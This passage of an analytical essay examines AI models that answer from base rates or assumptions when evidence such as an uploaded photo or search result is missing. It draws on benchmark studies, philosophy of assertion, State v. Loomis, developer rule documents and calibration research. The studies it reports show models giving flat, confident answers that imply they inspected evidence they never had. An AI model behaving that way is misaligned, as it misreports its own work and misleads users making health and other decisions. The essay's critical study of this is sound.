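|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts that the model filled | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 71% | 85% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 2% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 90% | 93% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6% | 9% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 25% | 56% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 2% | 17% |
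| | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 26% | 41% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 8% | 19% |

So both models could leave gaps unfilled, but they rarely did without the instruction. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which then withheld 7% of the answers that the material supported.

Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but a model answered that the score needed is 6.5. This is a classic case of default reasoning, because the model assumed that what is true of most programmes is true of the student's. The error is hard for a user to notice because the figure does appear in the source.

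Mohammadi counted a claim as unsupported even if the model hedged it or it was true, so the 71% and 90% are not rates of unmarked defaults. Some of the claims may have been rules that the model remembered correctly. One person wrote the cases and the scoring rules and did all the hand labelling. For answers given under the instruction, those labels agreed with one judge on only 20 of 30 parts and with the other on only 22.

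A gap in a list sometimes settles the question, whereas the gaps in that pilot's material never did. In some of their matched pairs, Min and colleagues made the type of source the only clue to whether a list was complete. For example, one version called its list of paper titles the "master index" and the other called the same list the "highlights digest". A missing title justifies answering "no" only if the list is the index. Across these pairs, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered "unknown" for 25% of the partial lists, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 13% and Gemma-4-12B for none.

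Results on real documents were more mixed. Given only part of the list of titles from two conference collections, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 74% of the time, Haiku 20% and Gemma 1%. Qwen's better score partly reflects a general tendency to answer "unknown", since it answered "no" only 35% of the time when it had the complete list and "no" was correct.

In a test with drug labels, models had to say whether a label's whole warnings section contained a certain phrase, such as "Impaired Renal Function", but they received only one subsection. Haiku correctly answered "unknown" 41% of the time, Gemma about 10% of the time, and Qwen every time. A wrong "no" could lead a reader to think that a drug carries no such warning, even though the model had only part of the section.

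Telling models to choose "unknown" when in doubt replaced some errors with others. For Qwen, the instruction cut unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised unjustified "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. In another condition, models had to describe what the question covered and what the list covered before judging whether the list was sufficient. When they got the judgement wrong, the first mistake was most often in their description of the list. All these tests allowed only two final answers, so they do not show whether the models would have hedged in their own words.

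### Details the user leaves out

Only the user knows some of the missing information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this with deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They first looked at 176 cases in which junior researchers had asked such an agent a question and later added details to it. The most common additions were the scope of the question, such as a period or population (45%), and exact technical terms (37%). In a third of the cases, the junior researchers added preferences about the answer.

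The researchers then removed these kinds of details from the questions in three benchmarks and gave the edited questions to three agents. They sorted the agents' behaviour into three categories: "unaware" (answering as if nothing was missing), "assume" (stating an assumption and carrying on), and "ask" (asking the user a question). The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for the versions with the most detail removed.

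| Agent | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 48–87% | 13–51% | 0.2–1% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 55–74% | 8–33% | 13–18% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80–93% | 6–18% | 0.5–2% |

Scores for how well the reports met the original request fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question did not mention surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs. A user who checked the citations in such a report could find that they all supported their claims, even though the report answered the wrong question.

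The agents' searches also contained more words that did not come from the user's question, earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were filling the gaps with parametric knowledge.

In three of the four conditions, report scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it was unaware that the question lacked a detail. This does not show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, as the researchers suggest. The scores also measured how well a report matched the original question, not whether the user could tell what the agent had assumed. Missing the gap is not always a fault either, since a question with a detail removed can still be a sensible, broader question.

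When a question has several possible meanings, models tend to pick the best-known one. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in conversations with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. Without instructions about ambiguity, the models usually answered straight away. On ambiguous factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. The paper reports that models favoured globally dominant readings, such as the US over the UK or a film over a radio programme, even when the user meant the other one, but it does not measure how often this happened.

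Assuming the most common meaning of a question is often sensible, but it scores poorly on this test. Dutta and colleagues ran a separate conversation for every meaning of each question, with about 3.2 meanings per question. A model that always chose the same meaning would therefore be right in only 31% of conversations, even if nearly every real user had that meaning in mind. GPT-5.4 did about as well, completing 32% of its conversations without a wrong assumption or a repeated or irrelevant question.

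When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. Many of the questions were repetitive or irrelevant, so the share of conversations without any of these problems dropped to 25%.

### From test rates to ordinary use

In most of these tests, nothing in the input showed that information was missing. An empty search looked like a successful one, and a partial list looked complete. Models often did better when something pointed to the problem, such as an error message or an instruction to report gaps. But the results for partial lists show that stating the rule is not always enough, because the model must also recognize that it applies.

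None of the studies measures how often people receive unmarked defaults in ordinary use. That depends on both how often evidence is missing and what the model does when evidence is missing. For example, if one image upload in 200 failed and 60% of those failures led to a mirage, 3 in every 1,000 questions about images would get one. The studies address only the model's behavior, because the researchers removed the evidence themselves or directed the models toward a known gap. Many of the models were also small, and developers have since released successors to several of the larger ones.

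The studies also did not include real users, so they do not show how many people would notice the problem in these answers. Someone who has just photographed a car can see that the number plate in the reply is wrong, but someone who asks whether a mole is malignant usually cannot check the answer.

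## Whether an answer from a default must be labelled as one

Models in these tests often gave default answers without marking them, which is a fault only if the user was owed a label. The argument for labelling has four premises:

1. A flat answer about a particular case implies that the speaker has grounds about that case.
2. A default answer has no such grounds.
3. The user might act differently on knowing this.
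4. The system can tell the user at small cost.

Therefore, the system should tell the user.

The conclusion also depends on the moral rule that someone who gives a false impression should correct it if the correction is easy and might matter. Few people would reject that rule, so the dispute is mostly about the other premises.

### What a flat answer implies

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how speakers convey more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and work out what else must then be true. Grice's maxim of quality includes the rule "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Someone who hears "the mole is benign" therefore infers that the speaker has adequate evidence for it.

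A flat statement seems to need more support than a high probability, so a base rate may not be enough. Consider a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If a friend tells its holder "your ticket lost" before the result is out, the holder will ask how the friend knows, and "just the odds" is a poor reply. A newspaper report of the result would justify the same words, even allowing for misprints.

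When a friend tells the holder of a lottery ticket that it lost, two accounts of assertion imply that the holder can reasonably take the friend to know something about that ticket beyond the odds. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know, and the odds alone do not let anyone know that a ticket lost. Matthew Weiner, in *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005), preferred an explanation closer to Grice's. The holder already knows the odds, so the friend would have no reason to speak without further information.

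However, people do make unqualified statements from base rates without misleading anyone. A doctor can say "your cold will be gone in a week" because the patient realizes that nobody can check the future. Weiner pointed out that confident predictions often sound fine even though the speaker does not know that they will come true. Listeners therefore interpret an unqualified answer according to what they think the speaker could check, and a user who has attached a photo thinks the system could look at it.

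The hedge in the mole example's reply, "almost certainly benign", does not show the user that the answer rests on a default. The user believes that the system has the photo, and a dermatologist who had just examined the mole might use the same words to express the doubt that remained. By contrast, "Your ticket almost certainly lost" is fine to say before the result is out, because the ticket holder knows that nobody has seen the result and can only take the hedge to refer to the odds.

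Users who know that chatbots sometimes guess still cannot tell from that alone which answers are guesses. The objection that users already know this does have some force against Grice's reasoning, which assumes a speaker with standards. Chat apps warn people that the AI can make mistakes, and someone who has read the warning has less reason to assume that an answer has proper grounds.

Suppose one upload in 200 fails, the system says "almost certainly benign" whenever it has no photo or sees nothing to flag, and every user knows this. Of 200,000 users, 178,508 get that reply, and 836 of those have malignant moles. A rational user who gets the reply should estimate the risk at 0.47%, slightly above the 0.45% that would be right if the system had certainly checked the photo. But the risk is 4% for the 1,000 users whose uploads failed, so their estimate is more than eight times too low, even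 though they correctly allowed for the possibility that the reply was a default.

### Whether a default gives grounds about the case

All inference uses priors, so the second premise can seem to count against every answer or none. The 33% risk after a flagged photo depends partly on the 4% base rate, and even the likelihood ratio of 12 comes from the system's performance on other people's moles. Frederick Schauer argued more generally in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence that looks individual also rests on generalizations.

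The premise allows evidence-based answers to draw on priors too. It requires only that a default answer contain nothing but priors about the matter in question. A photo would have raised or lowered the odds, depending on what it showed, but a failed upload leaves them unchanged.

Legal philosophers have tried to explain why this difference should matter even when the probabilities are equal, as they are for the eyewitness to the bus accident and the company with 70% of the buses. They call evidence like the market share "bare statistical evidence". Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), looked for a causal link between the evidence and the accident. The colour of the vehicle helped cause the witness's testimony, but the company's market share has no such connection with the accident. If a court correctly found against the company on its market share, it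 would be right by luck.

Martin Smith proposed another test in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), which is whether an error would need an explanation. If a witness names the wrong company, something must explain the mistake, such as bad light or a lie. If a company is blamed because it owns 70% of the buses and somebody else's bus did the damage, no explanation is needed, because 30% of the buses belong to others. An unexamined mole is similar. One in twenty-five is malignant, so no explanation is needed if a user's mole turns out to be one of them.

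Enoch and colleagues, who identified the difference as one of Sensitivity, thought courts should care about it because of incentives, not because courts should value knowledge for its own sake. If a court will hold a company liable because of its market share, the company gains less by driving carefully, since its conduct in the particular case does not affect the verdict. Moles do not respond to incentives, so this reason does not apply to them, though Sensitivity still distinguishes the two kinds of evidence. The reason for telling the user which kind an answer rests on has to come from the user's own interests.

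There are also serious arguments for accepting bare statistics. In a hundred such accidents, a court that always found against the company with 70% of the buses would be wrong about thirty times, while one that never did would be wrong about seventy times. David Papineau argued in *The Disvalue of Knowledge* that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics. Some courts have accepted market shares. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed people harmed by a drug to recover damages from its makers in proportion to their sales, because the victims could not show which company had made the pills.

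But accepting a statistic doesn't justify concealing that it is one. A judge willing to rely on the bus company's market share would still want to know that nobody had seen the bus, if only because a witness might yet come forward.

### The warning in State v. Loomis

Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a very similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores that rated him high risk from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The trial judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he had a right to an individual sentence and that the scores described groups.

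The court upheld the sentence. It let judges consider the scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning in every sentencing report that included them. According to one part of the warning, the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Other parts cover the secrecy of the method, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, concerns about racial disparities, and the fact that the software was developed for a different purpose.

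A COMPAS score is only partly a default, because it draws on the defendant's record and an interview. It resembles the narrow base rate for a seventy-year-old's mole, which uses some details of the case and ignores the rest. If a judge needs a warning about what such a score leaves out, a patient needs one at least as much for an answer that ignores how the mole looks. This analogy is only moral, because *Loomis* binds Wisconsin's courts in sentencing and places no legal duty on chatbot developers.

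### Whether the user would act differently

An answer based on an accurate base rate can be a good one. "Almost certainly benign" is right for 960 of the 1,000 users whose uploads failed, and a sensible doctor answering by telephone might offer similar reassurance. Learning what the answer is based on is useful only if it changes what someone does, and many users will do the same thing either way.

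Whether an answer from a default needs a label depends on how much risk a user will accept before seeing a doctor. Without a label, the user assumes that the system read their photo and that the risk is about 0.45%. With one, the user knows the risk is 4% and has a reason to send the photo again.

| Risk at which the user sees a doctor | After an unlabelled reply | After a labelled reply |
|---|---|---|
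| Below 0.45% | Sees a doctor | Sees a doctor |
| 0.45% to 4% | Does nothing | Sees a doctor, or sends the photo again first |
| 4% to 33% | Does nothing | Sends the photo again and sees a doctor if it is flagged |
| Above 33% | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The objection holds for the first and last rows, because some people would see a doctor regardless and others would not go even if the photo were flagged. Everyone in between has a reason to act on the label, and the middle rows cover most plausible attitudes to a possible cancer. A system can label the base rate and still give the user the good answer, by saying "I couldn't see the photo; about 4% of such moles are malignant." The objection applies to a system that refuses to give the 4% figure.

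### What a label costs

A sentence labelling an answer as a default takes a few seconds to read, but if a system adds such sentences to everything, people stop reading them. Drug safety alerts are a well-documented example. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Some of those alerts were right to override, but a doctor in the habit of dismissing them can dismiss an important one too.

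Developers also treat excessive caveats as a problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to user feedback. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so OpenAI evidently did not think flat assertion was the solution.

A caveat on every answer appears whether or not the system examined the case, so it gives the user no reason to change an estimate. A label that appears only when evidence is missing shows the user which answers rest on defaults. The *Loomis* warning is specific about the kind of evidence involved, but the same wording goes into every report that has a score, so it cannot help a judge tell a better-founded score from a worse one. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* expressed doubt that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, partly because they do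 not convey how strong the criticisms of the software are.

The objection is therefore a good reason to label selectively, but doing so has its own risk. Once users learn that a system labels its defaults, they will trust unlabelled answers more, so each default it fails to label will do more harm.

The fourth premise also depends on the system being able to tell when it has answered from a default. This is easy when an upload fails, because the app's ordinary software can detect the failure and display a message without relying on the model. Labelling may be harder when a search returns nothing because it used the wrong term, since the software gets no such signal and the model's own account of the basis for its answer may be unreliable.

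### When disclosure matters most

These considerations fit into a rough formula. Let *p* be the chance that the user wrongly believes the system examined the case, *q* the chance that correcting this belief changes what the user does, *G* the average gain when it does, and *K* the cost of the label, including the attention it takes from other labels. The label is worth including when

*p* × *q* × *G* > *K*

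An answer that implies the system inspected the evidence raises *p*. Evidence that the user can easily obtain raises *q*, because the user can then fill the gap. High stakes raise *G*. All three are high for the mole question, because the user sent a photo, can send it again in a minute, and may have cancer.

The terms multiply, so a label does little good when any one of them is close to zero. Someone who asks how much a typical newborn weighs doesn't suppose that the system weighed a baby, so *p* is negligible. For the user who asked for a zero in every blank field, *p* is zero. Reiter's airline system, which assumed that a traveller lived in Palo Alto, is an intermediate case. The stakes are low, but the traveller can correct the error with one word, so showing the assumed city beside the booking is probably worthwhile.

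Labelling an answer as a default can be useful even when the user cannot get the missing evidence. Suppose a hiker asks whether a river is safe to ford, and the system cannot get the current water level, so it answers from the usual level for May. The hiker may not be able to get the current level either, but if told that the answer assumes the usual level, they can still choose to walk to the bridge.

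The formula includes only consequences. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself not to correct a false belief you have caused will want labels even in some cases where the gain is tiny. Even on that view, the duty to label applies mainly where *p* is high, because otherwise there is no false belief to correct.

### What developers require of their models

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, included two rules that bore directly on defaults. One was to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, and the other was to express uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, records that both were guidelines, while the rule against lying was at the stronger "user" level. According to the October 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025), context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override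 a user-level rule. A user who asked for a one-word answer might therefore have overridden both guidelines without meaning to.

The guideline on uncertainty advised models to express it whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour, which is close to the third premise. But a model can express uncertainty without disclosing where its answer came from. The answer "96% likely to be benign" complies with the guideline but leaves the user believing that the system had seen the photo. The rule against lying also covered deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that detected that the photo was missing but didn't tell the user would break this rule, though a model that never detected the gap would not obviously be withholding anything deliberately.

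The October 2025 text also had a less prominent rule that fits the mole case better. OpenAI required a model that cannot carry out an instruction to say so explicitly. Asking about a mole and attaching its photo is, on a natural reading, an instruction to look at the photo. This rule was in the root-level section on following instructions, which neither users nor developers could override.

Two of the later revisions bear on default answers. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The mole question has a false premise, that the photo arrived. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision, which organizes the rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec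 Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A default answer that passes for a reading of the photo gives a false account of what the model did.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version also has a rule that a model should disclose an assumption or ask about it when the situation is unclear or sensitive or the action is costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. These conditions resemble high stakes and obtainable evidence in the formula. But the rule comes from a section on using memories, files and tool results, so it is most naturally read as covering what the model assumes about the user. That section also requires models to answer fully and accurately when users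 ask how their context was used, but a user who believes that the photo arrived has no reason to ask.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and noted that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. He also contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

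Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has no specific rule about defaults either, but several of its honesty standards apply. Claude must not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. It should be calibrated, and it should volunteer information the user would want unless other considerations outweigh this. Like a conscientious professional, it should also be honest about what it did and did not do. By that last standard, the reply about the mole should mention that Claude had not seen the photo, even though "almost certainly benign" is true for most users and well calibrated.

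Neither company generally requires models to label answers that rest on defaults. Both have rules that require a label in the mole example, if the model recognizes that the photo is missing. Anthropic's ban on misleading framing is the more direct argument for a label when the answer implies that the model inspected something, while OpenAI's rule on assumptions is more concrete about when to disclose. When a low-stakes answer rests on an ordinary base rate, both companies leave the decision to the model's judgement.

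Written rules do not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested older models against their developers' own published rules. A model wrote prompts to test each rule, and a model from the same company as the one being tested judged the responses. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers picked prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these rates do not measure compliance in ordinary use. The rules were also older, with Anthropic's dating from 2023 and Google's from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot.

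The wording of a rule also affected the scores. One OpenAI rule on imminent harm required a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had applied the rule literally and missed its purpose. Under a rule that required only uncertainty, a judge could instead be too lenient, passing a reply that included "96% likely to be benign" but never mentioned the missing photo.

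## What a stated confidence leaves out

Even a well-calibrated probability, such as "96% likely to be benign", leaves out how much evidence is behind it. It is therefore not enough disclosure on its own, though some people would accept it without any mention of the missing photo. A less fundamental problem is that the probabilities current models give are often wrong.

### How well models state their confidence

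Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model states in its output, in words or as a number. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) finetuned GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a confidence such as "61%". They took the training labels from GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question. If GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, even the correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence label. The model therefore learned to state a base rate, which was how often it answered that type of question correctly.

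Newer models will usually state a confidence if the prompt asks for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

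A quarter of the questions asked about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, models tended to state 25% confidence, which the prompt had told them was the chance level. The low number seems to mark these answers honestly as guesses, but it can do so only because there are four options and no reason to favour one. For the mole, the base rate alone justifies 96% confidence, so the user won't see a low number as a warning.

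Models do worse on some harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents and found that models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6-sol reported confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Fable 5's figures varied more.

Confidence figures that are much too high can still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, and it settled nine, or 10%. It settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. These figures were forecasts of success, not confidence in answers already given. Letting the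 model pick problems it rated highly probably also inflated the average.

Developers publish little to help users judge these figures. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the GPT-4 report was the last from a major developer to include calibration curves. The survey found no calibration metrics in later reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6.

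### Whether the number can itself be a default

A stated confidence is itself a default if the model would have given the same number whatever the details of the case. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing that models do this. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of a large set of maths questions from three small open-weight models. The stated confidences clustered on a few high values, whether the answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Wang and colleagues call this habitual spread of figures a "confidence prior".

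The clustering largely persisted after training that rewards calibration. One model trained this way, Qwen3-8B, had 39% lower accuracy on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

This is good evidence that models have favourite numbers, but it does not show that the numbers are pure defaults. Before this training, Qwen3-8B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on maths and 0.66 on general questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so giving every answer the same number would score 0.5. The model's numbers therefore depended on the case to some extent. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether removing or swapping evidence would change the number.

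Research on how models produce these figures suggests why the figures might stay high. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal activity just after its answer changed the confidence it then stated, while altering it just before the answer did not. The paper concludes that the stated confidence came from an assessment of how well the answer fitted the question. If that is generally true, a missing photo need not lower the figure much, because "benign" fits a question about a mole with or without the photo.

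Studies that reduce the evidence given to a model have found modest effects on its confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), leaving information out of medical cases lowered a model's confidence by about five percentage points. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of video frames a model received from 18 to 6, and its confidence changed by less than 6%. At a fixed confidence threshold, its error rate stayed about the same. The model's confidence predicted whether it was right no worse than before, but barely reflected the loss of two-thirds of the frames.

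### Calibration without looking

Better training could make the figures more accurate, but a system that gives every user the same 96% is already perfectly calibrated without examining any moles. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that every benchmark should report calibration, but they treat what evidence supports an answer as a separate question.

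*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* proves a related result for questions that come with varying amounts of evidence. It compares a model's confidence with its true chance of answering correctly, and splits the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = error in the average for each question + error in how confidence varies with the evidence

A perfectly calibrated model can still misstate how likely each of its answers is to be right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has a relevant document and 30% of the time when it doesn't, and it has the document half the time. If it always states 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but that figure is 30 points too low when it has the document and 30 points too high when it doesn't.

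Now suppose every mole photo arrives, and two systems answer "benign" to everyone but state different confidences. The first ignores the photos and always states 96%. The second states 67% if it flags the photo and 99.55% if it does not.

| System | Perfectly calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the photos | Yes | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| Reads the photos | Yes | 0.028 | 0.91 |

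Both Brier scores look excellent because most moles are benign, so a confident "benign" is usually right. AUROC reveals the first system's flaw, which is that its figure never distinguishes one mole from another. But a developer needs many moles with known diagnoses to calculate AUROC. A user sees only one number, and "96%" looks the same whether the system always states it or reached it by examining the mole.

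### The weight of evidence

A stated probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of an argument. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way, he wrote, we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes admitted that he was unsure how much importance to attach to weight.

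Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate weight with a coin of unknown bias. If someone starts out treating every bias as equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss will be heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so both estimates are 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51, because it has more weight.

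Applying this to a base rate takes some care, because a base rate is usually evidence about other cases. Suppose the 4% comes from a register of a million moles. That figure is very firm for the group, and another hundred moles would hardly change it, but a single photo can raise one user's risk from 4% to 33%. Similarly, suppose someone tosses a coin a million times, finds it fair, then tosses it once more and covers it. The record gives a probability of 0.5 that the covered coin is heads, but it doesn't show how the coin landed, as a glance at it would.

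A system could therefore mislead a user by calling its 4% "very well established", even if that description is true. The user would probably think there was strong evidence about their own mole, when there is none.

### Keeping ignorance apart from even odds

Several formal schemes record ignorance separately from probability. One replaces the single number with a range, so a coin known to be fair gets exactly 0.5 for heads, while a coin about which nothing is known gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Another, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets a reasoner leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing all of it between "true" and "false".

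Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, builds on that second idea and gives base rates an explicit place. An opinion about a statement consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, together with a base rate *a*. The probability is

P = b + a × u

The base rate thus fills in for whatever the evidence leaves open. For *r* observations supporting the statement and *s* against it, the usual rule sets b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2). The table applies this rule to the statements "heads" for the coin and "malignant" for the mole.

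| Evidence about the case | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Base rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, no tosses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin, 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin, 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mole, no photo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last row is purely a default answer. Belief and disbelief are both zero, so the whole 4% comes from the base rate, and anyone who saw the row would know the system had no evidence about the mole.

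It is hard to get a reliable value for *u*. For coin tosses, it can be calculated from the counts, but a photo or a medical history has no obvious count, and a model could make up three numbers as easily as one.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not solve the problem. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) asks a model many times whether a hypothesis is true and treats each yes or no like a coin toss. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to find experiments whose results change the model's answers, but it would fail as a measure of weight. Ten yeses out of ten give an estimate of 11/12, or 0.92, and a hundred out of a hundred give 101/102, or 0.99, with a narrower spread. The model has answered more often in the second case, but it has no more evidence about the hypothesis.

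### What the missing photo is worth

There is a good argument that what a stated confidence leaves out doesn't matter to someone who has to decide now. Suppose that seeing a doctor has a burden of 1, in a unit that combines money, time and worry, that a missed cancer has a burden of 20, and that the doctor never misses one. At a 4% risk of cancer, waiting has an average burden of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. That is less than 1, so the user should wait. The calculation uses only the probability and the burdens, so the result is the same whether the 4% is a bare base rate or comes from a careful examination.

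Many people resist this conclusion. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn they know is half red than from one whose mixture is unknown, even if they have no reason to think red is less likely in the second. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether this preference is rational.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on that dispute, because the user has a third option, to send the photo again. The value of information is how much a person can expect to gain by getting evidence before choosing.

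| Result of sending the photo | Chance | Risk of cancer | Best choice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.8% | 33% | See a doctor | 1 |
| Not flagged | 89.2% | 0.45% | Wait | 0.09 |

The expected loss is 0.108 + 0.08 = 0.188, compared with 0.8 for waiting without the photo. Sending the photo again therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.612, which is more than half the loss from seeing a doctor, and takes about a minute.

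A second user belongs to a group in which 28% of moles are malignant. This user's photo arrived and was clear, and the system did not flag it, which lowered the risk to 4%. The system would read the same photo the same way again, so resending it would add no information. "96% likely to be benign" is accurate and well calibrated for both users. Only the first user should resend the photo, but neither can tell from the number which situation they are in.

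The photo also wouldn't help someone who would see a doctor even after a clear reading, or wait even after a flag. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and that it helps whenever some possible result would change the choice.

So the argument for giving only a probability holds when the user has to choose immediately and cannot get more evidence. A user who can get more evidence also needs to know which evidence is missing.

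### How firmly models hold a belief

One possible remedy is to ask the system for a probability and a second figure for how firm that probability is. The coin experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues is a reason to be wary of the second figure.

Researchers gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin as either a record listing every toss in order or a summary giving only the numbers of heads and tails. A Bayesian reasoner would treat the two as the same evidence. They then showed each model 16 more tosses and measured how far its estimate moved.

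To turn that movement into a weight, they varied the share of heads in the old tosses and in the new ones. Let *a* be how strongly the final estimate depended on the old share and *S* how strongly it depended on the new share. With 16 new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

w = 16 × a / S

A Bayesian with 64 old tosses would have a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w would be 64. The table gives the weights the researchers measured for 64 old tosses. The ranges cover different models or two wordings of the question.

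| Models | Record of 64 tosses | Summary of 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models, answering directly | 20–53 | 9–151 |
| Three of these models, after reasoning | 58–67 | 58–67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67–72 | 39–49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58–59 | 59–64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 |

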